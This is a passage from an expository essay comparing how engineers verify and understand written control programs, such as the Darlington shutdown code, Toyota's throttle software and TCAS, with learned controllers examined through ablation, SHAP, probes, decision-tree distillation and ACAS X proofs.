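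The study can't show how often engineers misread a plant-sized program, because its questions had only one or two rungs. Adding the second rung lowered the average score from 87.3% to 82.4%, a difference the researchers call negligible in size. The written comments are more relevant to large programs. In 27 of the 79 usable comments, respondents wrote that ladder logic doesn't suit large or complex projects, and in 23 they wrote that it is easy to use and understand. These views are compatible, since the respondents who called it easy almost always added that they meant simple tasks.

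Several respondents said they have trouble following programs in which one rung's output feeds another. Fronchetti and colleagues explain that any rung can read or write the shared registers, so a change to one can affect any other. The overridden pump rung is an example. These comments are opinions, but the shared registers are part of the language, and the problem they cause gets worse as programs grow.

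### Reading everything at Darlington

At the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario, a group of engineers carefully read all the code for the two independent shutdown systems, which monitor the reactor and stop it if conditions become unsafe. These were the first nuclear safety systems in Canada to run on software. The code came to 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 of Pascal, according to *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, who helped check it. The utility, Ontario Hydro, had tested the software extensively, but many design documents didn't exist, and the regulator would not let the plant start until someone had verified the code.

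The regulator turned to the computer scientist David Parnas, who proposed a procedure described in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011). One group used the existing documents and expert knowledge of the reactors to write a mathematically precise account of what each system should do. Another group worked from the code and wrote a table for each subprogram that gave its outputs in terms of its inputs, without intermediate variables. A team that had not helped make the code tables then compared the two sets of tables and investigated every difference. Finally, the utility's staff walked the regulator through the results, with an independent consultant as moderator.

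For the pump rule, such a table would look like this:

| Level | Pump |
|---|---|
| Above 80 | On |
| Below 20 | Off |
| From 20 to 80 | Same as before |

The third row has no line of its own in the code. *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003) describes a later version of the method, which requires that the conditions in a table never overlap and together cover every case. Leaving out the middle row would break that rule.

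Kelly shows a sample file of 433 lines. Only 34 of them do anything when the program runs, and the rest are mostly comments and declarations. The file needed about 21 pages of tables, and the full set filled 24 thick binders. The team did nearly all of this by hand, and Kelly and many others worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year. He estimates the cost at $18 million, apparently from 60 people working 60 hours a week for 52 weeks at $100 an hour, though he also puts the total at upwards of $30 million. Interest on the station came to about $1.8 million a day, so even $30 million equals the interest on only about 17 days of delay. Few factories could justify the expense of reading their code on those grounds.

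In 1990, after a year of careful reading had established what the programs did, the regulator accepted that the systems would work safely and gave the station a provisional licence, but it did not allow any changes to the software. According to Wassyng and colleagues, it judged that the designs were not maintainable enough and that checking a modified version might mean repeating the entire verification. Ontario Hydro had to redesign the software.

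People who worked on the project disagree about its value. Kelly believes that the money bought no increase in safety, because the checkers put huge effort into comparing code with requirements and ignored things like the compiler and the timing. Wassyng and colleagues consider the methods that grew out of the project largely a success, and think it misleading to judge them by the costly first round. Two of them had been consultants to the utility, so neither account comes from an outsider. But even the defenders say that verifying code after it is finished is much harder than it needs to be. For the redesigned software, the regulator's staff no longer went through everything, but walked through a part they chose after development had ended, so that the developers couldn't prepare.

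### Two reviews of Toyota's throttle code

The engine control software in a car is much larger. After drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves, the US Congress asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate, and the agency brought in NASA. According to Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software*, 30 NASA engineers spent ten months on the study and examined more than 280,000 lines of code, partly with three static analysis tools. In slides on the case, Koopman (2014) shows that the throttle control used two processors, each with its own software.

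NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* came out in February 2011. U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said that "there is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". His department said the only known causes were mechanical, such as floor mats that could trap the pedal.

Michael Barr and Philip Koopman, two engineers working for people suing Toyota, then examined the code. According to *Toyota*, a blog post by PVS-Studio, a company that sells code-checking tools, they took 20 months and wrote about 800 pages each. In October 2013, Barr told an Oklahoma jury that software defects could make a car accelerate without the driver causing it, and the jury found against Toyota.

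The reviews conflict less than the headlines suggest. NASA's team looked for a cause and did not find one, which doesn't prove that there was none. *NHTSA-NASA Study of Unintended Acceleration in Toyota Vehicles* (2011) quotes the team's statement that no single analysis technique could reliably catch every vulnerability. LaHood's statement was much more confident. Barr had to persuade a jury about one crash, and a defect that could open a throttle may not have opened it that day.

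The size of the code also made disagreement more likely. At Darlington, sixty people read 20,000 lines in a year, or about 330 lines each. At that rate, reading Toyota's code would have taken 840 person-years, and NASA's study took at most 25. Neither team can have read the whole program as closely as the Darlington checkers did, so both had to rely on tools and on their own judgement about which parts mattered. Experts who choose different tools or parts can reach different conclusions from the same code.

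Secrecy was a simpler obstacle for outsiders. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that the agency had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to find out how it and NASA had reached their conclusions. Barr and Koopman worked in a guarded room with the phones disabled, and nobody could carry papers in or out. Publishing the code would have removed this kind of opacity, but its 280,000 lines would have taken just as long to read.

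### Counting paths

A path is one route through a program's conditions, and every yes-or-no branch can double the number of routes. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, estimate that typical software has about one such branch in every ten lines. A program of *M* lines with a branch every *N* lines then has

2^(*M*/*N*) paths.

A 300-line program with 30 branches has 2³⁰ paths, or about 1.07 billion. The paper rounds this to 10⁸, which is ten times too low. Testing every path at one per second would take 34 years. A 3,000-line program, still small for a plant, has 300 branches and about 2×10⁹⁰ paths, too many for any computer to test.

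Symons and Horner conclude that nobody can know how errors are distributed in a typical program of more than a few hundred lines. They were writing about scientific software, but the same arithmetic applies to a PLC program and to a neural network like the one that runs the pump. Each of that network's eight hidden units is either zero or not, which allows up to 256 combinations, and a network with three layers of 128 units allows up to 2³⁸⁴. If tracing every path were the only way to understand a program, large rule-based programs and large networks would be equally impossible to understand.

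But people rarely understand programs by tracing every path. A program with 30 alarm checks, each of which compares one sensor with one limit and lights its own lamp, has about a billion paths. Yet a reader can understand it from 30 short rules. A tester needs only 60 cases, one on each side of every limit, because no check affects any other. The path count becomes a problem when branches share variables, as with the two rungs that drive one pump.

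Engineers can reduce the number of paths to check by dividing a program into modules that affect each other only through a few known signals. Ten modules with ten branches each have 10 × 2¹⁰, or 10,240, paths when checked one module at a time, compared with about 10³⁰ when all hundred branches are checked together. This works only if the modules really are separate and someone also checks the signals between them.

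The Darlington redesign followed this approach. One of its two systems had about 60 modules containing 280 small programs. According to Wassyng and Lawford, the designers listed the changes they expected and used the list to decide what each module should hide from the others. They also verified a range of values for many constants. In the pump example, a proof that the tank stays below 90% if the pump starts at any level from 50% to 83% would let an engineer later change the starting level from 80% to 75% without a new proof.

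### Checking without walking every path

Even with good modules, Lawford and Wassyng warn, there is too much detail for a person to catch everything by review alone, and tests can't cover every input. Static analysis tools can partly help by searching a whole program for suspicious patterns, such as two rungs that drive the same output. Such a tool would find the overridden pump rung in seconds, but it could not determine whether 80 is the right number. Fischer notes that standard computer science tools need adapting before they work on industrial control code, and that only a few suppliers support the PLC languages.

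Model checking goes further, since it can show that a program never breaks a stated condition. Weiß and colleagues describe CBMC, a checker that accepts code in a Siemens PLC language. It translates the program into an intermediate form, unrolls the loops where it can and turns the result into equations. A solver then searches for values that satisfy the equations but break the condition.

For the pump rule, the equation for one cycle gives the pump's new state from the level and its old state, just as the three-row table does. Suppose the pump must run whenever the level is above 80. The solver searches for a level above 80 with the new state off and finds none, which proves the condition for every level and both old states without listing any cases. If the condition said 75, the solver would return a counterexample, such as a level of 78 with the pump off. If the program included the later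 rung with the manual button, the solver would find a counterexample at a level of 90 with the button not pressed.

The checker can miss a problem if the condition it is given is incomplete. The check above passes even though a failed sensor that reads zero would let the tank overflow. To find that problem, an engineer has to represent the true level and the sensor reading as separate variables that can differ. The checker would then quickly produce a case where the tank is full and the reading is zero. But an engineer who thinks to do this has already noticed the problem, which the original programmer may have missed.

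Symons and Horner anticipated the appeal to model checking. They replied that it presumes the software behaves like a well-understood model, and that establishing this generally takes about as long as testing every path. They concede much more in a later paper, *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (2019), where they accept that model checkers have verified hardware circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states. They also give the example of a controller designed to make buildings more resistant to earthquakes. The checker found errors in the design, some of which would have made the buildings less resistant.

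Their remaining claim is that no method can verify all software. The proof requires a program to match every mathematical model of its specification, including exotic versions of arithmetic. One of their reviewers objected that people don't normally mean these when they say "arithmetic". Even if the proof succeeds, a plant owner only needs a method that works for her program. Control code is a fairly good candidate for verification because a PLC program has to finish within one short cycle, so its loops are usually short enough for a checker to unroll.

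Researchers had methods for verifying PLC code by the early 1990s, but in 2021 Weiß and colleagues still described formal verification as not widely used in industry. They blame poor tool support and a bad fit with the way PLC engineers work. They wrote a plain description of the technology for PLC professionals and tried it on ten of them, who mostly found it easy to follow. Ten people are too few to tell whether the industry would adopt formal verification. If a checker could handle a plant's code but nobody has run it, whatever it would have found stays hidden through neglect.

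## Can a learned controller be taken apart and understood?

Decomposition means splitting a system into parts that people can understand separately and then together. The Darlington designers did this when they divided their program into modules. A trained network has layers and units, but training adjusts all the weights together to improve a single score, so it does not give any unit its own function.

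In the small pump network, when the pump is off and the level rises past 79%, hidden units 1, 3, 5 and 7 together push the output above zero. When the pump is running, units 1, 4, 5 and 6 keep it on until the level drops below 20%. No single unit stores the starting level, and units 1 and 5 help set both the starting and stopping levels. Researchers call this a distributed representation, in which each function depends on many weights and each unit serves several functions.

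Suppose an engineer switches off unit 1 to find out what it does, a method called ablation. The pump then starts at 91% instead of 79%, which breaks the requirement to stay below 90%, and stops at 39% instead of 20%. If she removed the `level < 20` contact from the ladder rung, the pump would never stop, and she would know what the contact was for. Unit 1 shifts two thresholds by different amounts, which is not a function anyone would have specified.

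Written programs also have shared parts, such as registers that any rung can change, but a register usually has a name, and a programmer chose each use of it. A network's units have no such names, so a reader has no list of functions to look for and can't tell when she has found them all.

### Which inputs matter?

The quickest methods examine only how the network's output depends on its inputs. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. Near the starting level, with the pump off, a rise of one percentage point in the level adds 0.028 to the pump network's output. Near the stopping level, with the pump on, it adds 0.014. These slopes confirm that the network responds to the level in the right direction, but they are not enough to work out the starting level of 79 or the stopping level of 20.

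Feature attribution divides the credit for a particular decision among the inputs. A popular method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. For example, the pump network's output is 1.29 when the level is 85% and the pump is running, and −0.75 in a reference case where the level is 50% and the pump is off. The two inputs share the difference of 2.04. The level gets 0.92 if it is changed first, but only 0.70 if the pump state is changed first. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the level gets 0.81 and the pump state 1.23.

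An engineer could easily misread this result. The pump state gets more credit, but the pump would run at 85% even if it had been off. The credit each input gets also depends on the choice of reference case.

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on a more realistic controller. It runs three 30 kW compressors that supply compressed air to a tool factory. One of the compressors can only be on or off. The network has two layers of 128 units and a memory component. The researchers trained it in a simulation based on two weeks of factory measurements, with a reward that penalized electricity use, excess pressure and switching too often.

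The researchers first held the pressure at five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At the lower pressures, the network raised output as demand rose. The response was smooth with one compressor, but with three it jumped as more machines came on. This test is like running the pump network through its 2,002 cases, but it covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. The version with three compressors and three forecast values has seven inputs, so a grid with only ten values for each would have ten million points.

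They then averaged the sensitivities over 800 random states and computed SHAP values for 120. Pressure came first by both methods, and the demand forecast for the next five seconds usually came second. But in the seven-input version, SHAP ranked the load on one compressor above that forecast, while the sensitivities ranked it below, so an engineer who asks which of the two inputs matters more gets a different answer from each method. Both answers can be correct, because a sensitivity measures the effect of a tiny change and SHAP measures the effect of replacing typical values with the actual ones.

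A SHAP ranking of a controller's inputs can expose a bad controller. After only five rounds of training, SHAP ranked that same compressor load above pressure, which makes no physical sense. A sensible ranking is weaker evidence that a controller is good, because it averages over the sampled states. SHAP would still rank pressure first for a controller that reacted wrongly to one rare combination of readings. Bezold and colleagues also added up the settings of all the compressors before calculating the SHAP values, so the values can't explain why the network chose one machine over another.

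The researchers calculated from recorded demand that the network would have used about 4% less energy than the factory's installed controller on a representative day, though it did not run the real compressors. They could inspect every weight in the network, but the installed controller's logic is proprietary, which made that controller harder to examine.

### Reading a plan and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that uses the outputs of some hidden units to predict something of interest, such as what the controller will do ten steps later. A good prediction shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a thermometer on a pipe may track the load on a boiler even if no rung of the control program reads it. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change it and check whether the controller's behaviour changes.

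The most detailed work of this kind uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. Good players plan ahead because boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or planning procedure. The network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

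Their probe took the 32 numbers for one square and predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. It did far better than a similar probe that was given only the board, so the network had computed something about its own future moves. The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and its pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one.

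They tested 200 levels in which the player had two routes and 200 in which a box did. Depending on the layer they altered, the player took its long route in 90% to 99% of cases, and the box took its long route in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar size produced the long route in 28% to 34% of cases for the player and 4% to 32% for the box. Disturbing the network therefore explains some of the effect, but not most of it.

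Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and tested it on harder levels. The table shows results for four probes. The F1 score measures how well a probe finds the right answers and avoids wrong ones, and 100 is perfect. The other columns give the percentage of cases in which the player's behaviour changed to match when the researchers changed what the probe read. In the best case, they counted a success if any alternative worked.

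| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Behaviour follows, average | Behaviour follows, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Four probes would have counted as discoveries on prediction alone, but only the box probe found something that the network clearly relies on. The probe for the next box scored 74.2, yet changing what it read hardly ever changed what the player did.

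A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, took the same network apart by hand. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and a channel is a grid of numbers laid over the board. They looked at all 96 channels and found that many mark a route. For example, one channel has high values on the squares where a box will move right, and another has high values where a box will move down.

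They also worked out how the network builds the routes. It applies small blocks of weights, called kernels, at every square. Some kernels mark the squares next to boxes and targets. Others copy a mark one square further in the same direction, so a route grows forwards from each box and backwards from each target until the two ends meet. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it so that another can grow. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers made the values at certain walls positive, the network planned a route straight through a wall, which is what should happen if this account is correct.

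This is close to what an engineer means by understanding a program, because it lets someone change the network on purpose. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. After the researchers multiplied the kernels that extend routes by 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 level. They knew which weights to change and what would happen, much as an engineer does when she changes 80 to 75.

Earlier descriptions of the network were less complete. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not compare several plans and pick the best. The 2025 paper describes a mechanism that chooses between competing routes, and likens the channel values to estimates of how good each move is. The researchers were studying the same network but had moved from using probes to examining its weights.

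### Copying the policy into a tree

Engineers can distill a network, which means replacing it with a readable model that behaves the same way, instead of explaining the network itself. The usual replacement is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The pump network becomes a tree with three questions. The first is whether the pump is running. If it is, the next question is whether the level is above 19.7%. If the pump is off, the next question is whether the level is above 79.2%.

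Distilling a harder policy takes more care, because a tree that copies the network imperfectly will eventually make a mistake and reach a situation that never came up when the network ran, where it has no example to follow. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced a method called VIPER to deal with this. The network runs first, and a tree learns to copy it. Then the tree runs, the network labels every situation the tree reached with the action the network would have taken, and a new tree learns from all the examples so far.

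VIPER also picks examples according to how much a mistake would cost. In a state *s*, this cost is

*V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *V*(*s*) is the total reward the network can expect from there and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if it takes action *a* first. The minimum picks out the worst action. For the pump, a wrong choice at 50% costs almost nothing and a wrong choice at 89% could cause an overflow, so most of the examples would come from near the limits.

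The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, counting both questions and final actions, and were about a tenth of the size of those from an older method. They got perfect scores in two versions of the video game Pong and in balancing a pole on a cart. Because trees have a regular structure, a solver could also check them. In the simpler Pong game, it found a case in which the tree would lose, which the researchers removed by making the paddle slightly longer. A proof about the tree does not cover the network it came from, so a plant relying on the proof would have to install the tree.

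Decision trees grow quickly when a controller combines readings. Suppose a controller pumps liquid from tank A to tank B whenever A is fuller than B. Code can do this with one comparison, `levelA > levelB`, and a network can do it with a single unit. Each question in an ordinary decision tree compares one reading with one fixed number, so the tree has to divide the range of B into bands and set a threshold for A in each. With *k* equal bands it needs 2*k* − 1 questions, and if all combinations of levels are equally likely, it disagrees with the rule in 1/(4*k*) of cases. If the controller instead fills B whenever B is below the average of A and C, the same method needs 2*k*² − 1 questions and disagrees in 1/(6*k*) of cases.

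| Agreement with the rule | Questions, two tanks | Questions, three tanks |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | 9 | 31 |
| At least 99% | 49 | 577 |
| At least 99.9% | 499 | 55,777 |

The tree with 499 questions has 999 nodes, which is within VIPER's range. A technician could trace any one decision through about nine questions, so the tree gives good run transparency. It is also much easier to check than most programs of its length, because it has only 500 paths, while a ladder program with 499 independent branches would have 2⁴⁹⁹. But someone reading the whole tree would struggle to recognise "A is fuller than B" in it. The thresholds have no names or comments and were chosen only because they fit the examples, so reading the tree is like reading old code whose authors have left.

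Better algorithms can avoid some of this growth. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are larger than they need to be for their performance. But a tree that is too small copies the network badly, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that such a tree also controls badly. The alternative is to train a readable policy from the start, as with the control formula for the polymerisation reactor. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers work up to 2024, counts 54 papers that took this approach and 34 that fitted a readable copy to an opaque policy, half of them using decision trees.

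Other kinds of readable copy grow similarly. In *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, Yin, Lam and Watson (2026) fit rules such as "if the pressure is low and the demand is high, then", each followed by a formula with one coefficient per input and a constant. Their rules cover every combination of labels, so seven inputs with only three labels each (low, medium and high) would require 2,187 rules and 17,496 coefficients. That is nearly as many as the 17,536 weights and biases in the two 128-unit layers of a network with seven inputs, like the one for the compressors.

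Yin and colleagues reduce the problem by explaining only the region around a chosen state. They can also run the copy and the original controller from the same starting point and adjust the copy until the plant responds similarly to both. Comparing the plant's responses matters because a small error in one action changes the next reading, and the errors can add up. They also note that engineers and operators find some conventionally designed controllers hard to follow because of the mathematics. This obstacle is what Burrell calls lack of skill, and training would help.

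There is much less evidence about whether people can use the results. Yin and colleagues tested their explanations with simulated users. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) cite controlled studies in which a different kind of explanation, based on what-if cases, improved people's understanding of a learned policy, but they add that researchers had so far applied such explanations only in simple settings such as Atari games. These studies don't establish that a plant engineer would find a fault faster with a distilled tree than with the network and a spreadsheet.

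### How much have researchers explained?

At least some trained networks can be partly decomposed. Taufeeque and colleagues found parts of the Sokoban network with jobs that a person can describe. Nobody specified those parts, yet similar kernels turned up in four other networks that the team trained independently. The Sokoban network is much larger than many controllers, with 1.29 million parameters, roughly forty times as many as the chemical-process network described earlier.

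The comparison makes the explanation look somewhat better than it is. About 0.8 million of the 1.29 million parameters are in a final layer that turns the finished plan into a move, and a probe with 135 parameters could do that job with 77.9% accuracy. The design also makes the network easier to understand, because every channel is a map of the board on which a person can see a route. The compressor network has no such map, so a plan to raise the pressure over the next 25 seconds would have no recognizable shape.

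The explanation is also incomplete. The researchers labelled 75 of the 96 channels and found no pattern in the other 21. Erasing the information that the 59 route channels carried from one step to the next lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, so they also matter, though less. A simple formula based on the positions of objects and their future moves predicted the box channels with a correlation of 66%, which the researchers treat as a lower bound.

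This is an impressive result for a puzzle, but in a safety case the unexplained remainder could be the most important part, because it might hide the kind of unrequested response that tracing can't catch. Someone who reads a whole program at least knows they have seen every line. Researchers can sometimes prove that a network never breaks a stated condition without explaining how the network works, as they have for aircraft collision avoidance, but such a proof doesn't cover conditions nobody stated.

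None of the networks or trees in these studies controlled a real plant. The Sokoban and Pong players worked in games, and the compressor network worked with simulated and recorded data. No one seems to have examined a trained controller as closely as Darlington's code was examined, so we don't yet know how much of a real controller would remain unexplained under a fair test.

### Copying and replaying

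An investigator can copy a network, run it a million times, switch off any unit, and restore the original in seconds. Nobody can do these things with a running plant, and all the Sokoban experiments depended on them.

Gajcin and colleagues answered what-if questions about a network that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing scheme. They picked 100 moments from a run and, for each, searched for a similar situation in which the network would have acted differently. One method goes back several steps in the simulation and tries other sequences of actions until it finds one that leads to a different decision. It succeeded in 99% of cases and took about 71 seconds for each, while two other methods that search forwards from the chosen moment took 35 and 191 seconds. To do this, the researchers had to add a function that could put the simulator into any state they chose.

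After a tank overflows, nobody can return it to its earlier level, repeat the same inflow, and try a different sensor. Engineers can repeat a test like this on a learned controller, but they can also do it with a PLC program by running a copy on a spare controller or in software. Repeatable testing is therefore an advantage over the plant, but not over written rules. The owner of a learned controller is probably more likely to have a simulator, because most such controllers were trained in one.

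A replay still can't show anything the simulator leaves out. For example, a simulator that treats the sensor reading as the true level can't show the pump network letting the tank overflow after a sensor failure.

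## What does one task built by both methods show? The case of aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers have built the same aircraft safety function as written rules, as a computer-generated table, and as neural networks trained to reproduce such a table. All three warn of an imminent collision and advise a manoeuvre to avoid it. Comparisons between written and learned controllers usually involve different tasks as well as different methods, but here the task is nearly the same. For each version, one can ask where the designers stated their intent, whether a person can read the logic, whether anyone can prove properties of it, and how engineers correct bad advice.

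### Four hundred pages of rules

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is required on large passenger and cargo aircraft. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes its main steps. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate the time to closest approach and the miss distance. If both are small, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of *g*. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest climb or descent rate that gives enough. Many other rules deal with noisy sensors, slow pilots and several intruders at once.

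In *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems*, Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992) wrote such rules in a formal language that aviation experts could review without being computer scientists or mathematicians. Leveson (1998) recalls in *Designing a Requirements Specification Language for Reactive Systems* that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and an industry committee adopted the language for the official specification. That specification is about 400 pages long, according to the University of Washington's *TCAS specification*.

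*Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* reproduces one TCAS rule in a similar notation. An aircraft counts as "other traffic" if it is on the ground. An aircraft whose altitude reports have stopped also counts if its bearing or range is invalid, or if both are valid but it is neither nearby nor a potential threat. A pilot who has never programmed can check each clause, and might ask why an aircraft on the ground gets the same label as one whose altitude is unknown.

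Readable rules did not prevent a serious flaw in version 7, which engineers completed in 2000. This version could reverse an advisory, for example from climb to descend, during an encounter between two TCAS aircraft. But Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar explain in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* that it kept the original direction as long as that direction would work if the pilot obeyed. Even when the pilot did the opposite, it predicted the aircraft's path as if the pilot were obeying. Another rule blocked a reversal while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012).

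In 2002, TCAS told one crew over Überlingen, Germany, to climb and another to descend. An air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they did, so both aircraft descended and collided. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic agency, lists the flaw as a contributing factor in this accident and one in Japan the year before.

EUROCONTROL analysts had predicted trouble with the reversal rules, and monitoring later revealed 12 incidents. A European team used two events at one airline to estimate that the flaw would cause one mid-air collision every four years in Europe. Because the estimate relied on so few events, the true rate could have been eight times lower or almost four times higher.

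The correction changes two rules. TCAS now checks whether its own aircraft is moving against the advisory and, if so, uses the actual vertical speed in its projection. The engineers also relaxed the minimum height difference for a reversal.

Anyone can follow these changes, but no one can tell from reading them how much safer they make flying. Zeitlin and colleagues report five independent evaluations, some of which simulated more than a million encounters in a run. In one, where one crew ignored its advisory, the changes cut the risk of a near mid-air collision from 9.7% to 8.1% of the risk without TCAS. In simulations of the kind of encounter that exposed the flaw, the risk fell by 46%. The new rules did slightly worse than the old ones when every pilot obeyed, but better once compliance fell below about 99%.

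EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) dates the discovery of the reversal problem to 2000, and its *TCAS Safety Study* (2010) dates the release of the corrected standard to 2008. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop TCAS, have written that its rules are difficult to revise because they are complex. They were working on a replacement at the time, but the fact that two changes took eight years supports their claim.

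### From rules to costs

The replacement, ACAS X, has no hand-written rules for the basic choice between advisories. Its engineers write a model of encounters that gives the probability that each aircraft will climb, descend or stay level, with and without an advisory. They also assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, a small one to each advisory, and others to reversing or strengthening an advisory. A computer then uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of a possible collision, to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation.

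A small example with invented numbers shows the method. The intruder flies level, and the other aircraft's height relative to it comes in blocks. Being in the same block at closest approach counts as a collision and costs 1,000, and each advisory costs 20. Without an advisory, the aircraft moves up one block in the next time step with probability 0.4, moves down one with probability 0.4 and stays put with probability 0.2. After a climb advisory, it moves up one block with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.1, and stays put with probability 0.1. A descend advisory is the mirror image. The expected cost of action *a* in state *s* is

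*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′),

where *c*(*a*) is the cost of the action itself, *P* is the probability of reaching state *s*′ next, and *V*(*s*′) is the lowest expected cost from there on.

One step before closest approach, with both aircraft at the same height, doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. Climbing has an expected penalty of 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 120, so the program chooses an advisory. If the aircraft is one block above the intruder, climbing removes the danger for a penalty of 20, while doing nothing has an expected penalty of 400.

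The program stores these results and moves back one step. At the same height, waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 20 = 40 and climbing has an expected cost of 20 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 120 = 48, so waiting is now the better choice.

| Height relative to intruder | Two steps before: best action | Expected cost | One step before: best action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks above | None | 8 | None | 0 |
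| One block above | Climb | 22 | Climb | 20 |
| Same height | None (wait) | 40 | Climb or descend | 120 |
| One block below | Descend | 22 | Descend | 20 |
| Two blocks below | None | 8 | None | 0 |

The aircraft heading straight for the intruder gets no advisory, though its neighbours above and below do, because it will probably drift up or down by itself. One advisory in the same direction will then take it clear. Kochenderfer and colleagues found a notch like this in plots of a simplified ACAS X, and it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. If the penalty for an advisory were 10 instead of 20, the total penalty would be 29 for an immediate climb and 30 for waiting, so the notch would disappear. Whoever set the penalty therefore decided whether the aircraft waits, though nobody wrote a rule about waiting.

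The actual problem may need 10 million states. In 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB.

The designers expressed their intent in the costs and the encounter model, and no entry in the table has its own requirement. To learn why the table recommends a climb in some situation, an engineer can rerun the calculation and compare the alternatives. She may also find that the developers chose a particular cost only because it gave acceptable results, since they revised the logic through six rounds of simulation to improve its behaviour.

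Mistaken assumptions can also cause bad advice in ACAS X, as they did in the TCAS reversal rules. The simplified ACAS X never issued an advisory in the last five seconds before a possible collision, because in its model every pilot took exactly five seconds to respond. When the researchers allowed for faster responses, the advisories moved closer to the moment of collision. In simulations by the developers, the full system left 4.8% of the near-collision risk that would exist without any such system, compared with 9.0% for TCAS. It also issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, a situation the model had left out. To correct such a problem, engineers can change the model or the costs, recompute the table and upload it, without editing any code.

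So nobody chose the individual numbers in ACAS X for a reason, a feature that many people find troubling in learned controllers. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, describes the whole family as using machine learning, though the method above needs neither a neural network nor training examples. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) called the new approach a significant challenge for verification and certification.

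### Proving where the table is safe

The version of ACAS X that Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) studied in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* combines two tables, with about 0.7 million and 38 million points, too many to check by hand. They instead worked out from the physics of flight when each advisory is safe, then compared the results with the table. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

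Suppose both aircraft are level at the same height and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. The pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of *g*, about 8 feet per second squared. Once the aircraft has reached its climbing speed, its gain in height after *t* seconds is

25(*t* − 5) − 39 feet,

which passes 100 feet at about 10.6 seconds. The advisory is safe if the aircraft need longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally. This is a simplification, and the proof by Jeannin and colleagues also allows for the pilot accelerating the wrong way during the delay. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that following advisories from within these safe regions never leads to a near mid-air collision.

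The comparison showed that parts of the table were provably safe, but that in some situations following it could lead to a near mid-air collision. The researchers reported these situations to the development team. Some may be harmless, because the analysis rejects any advisory that would not stay safe indefinitely, even if ACAS X would strengthen or reverse it a few seconds later.

The proof assumes that sensors are perfect, neither aircraft turns, and the intruder never changes its vertical speed. It also leaves out the "online costs", which adjust the table's scores during flight, for example near the ground. Within these limits, the safe regions hold for any version of the table, so a new table needs a new comparison with those regions but not a new proof. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) still builds on this safety theorem.

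### Squeezing the table into a network

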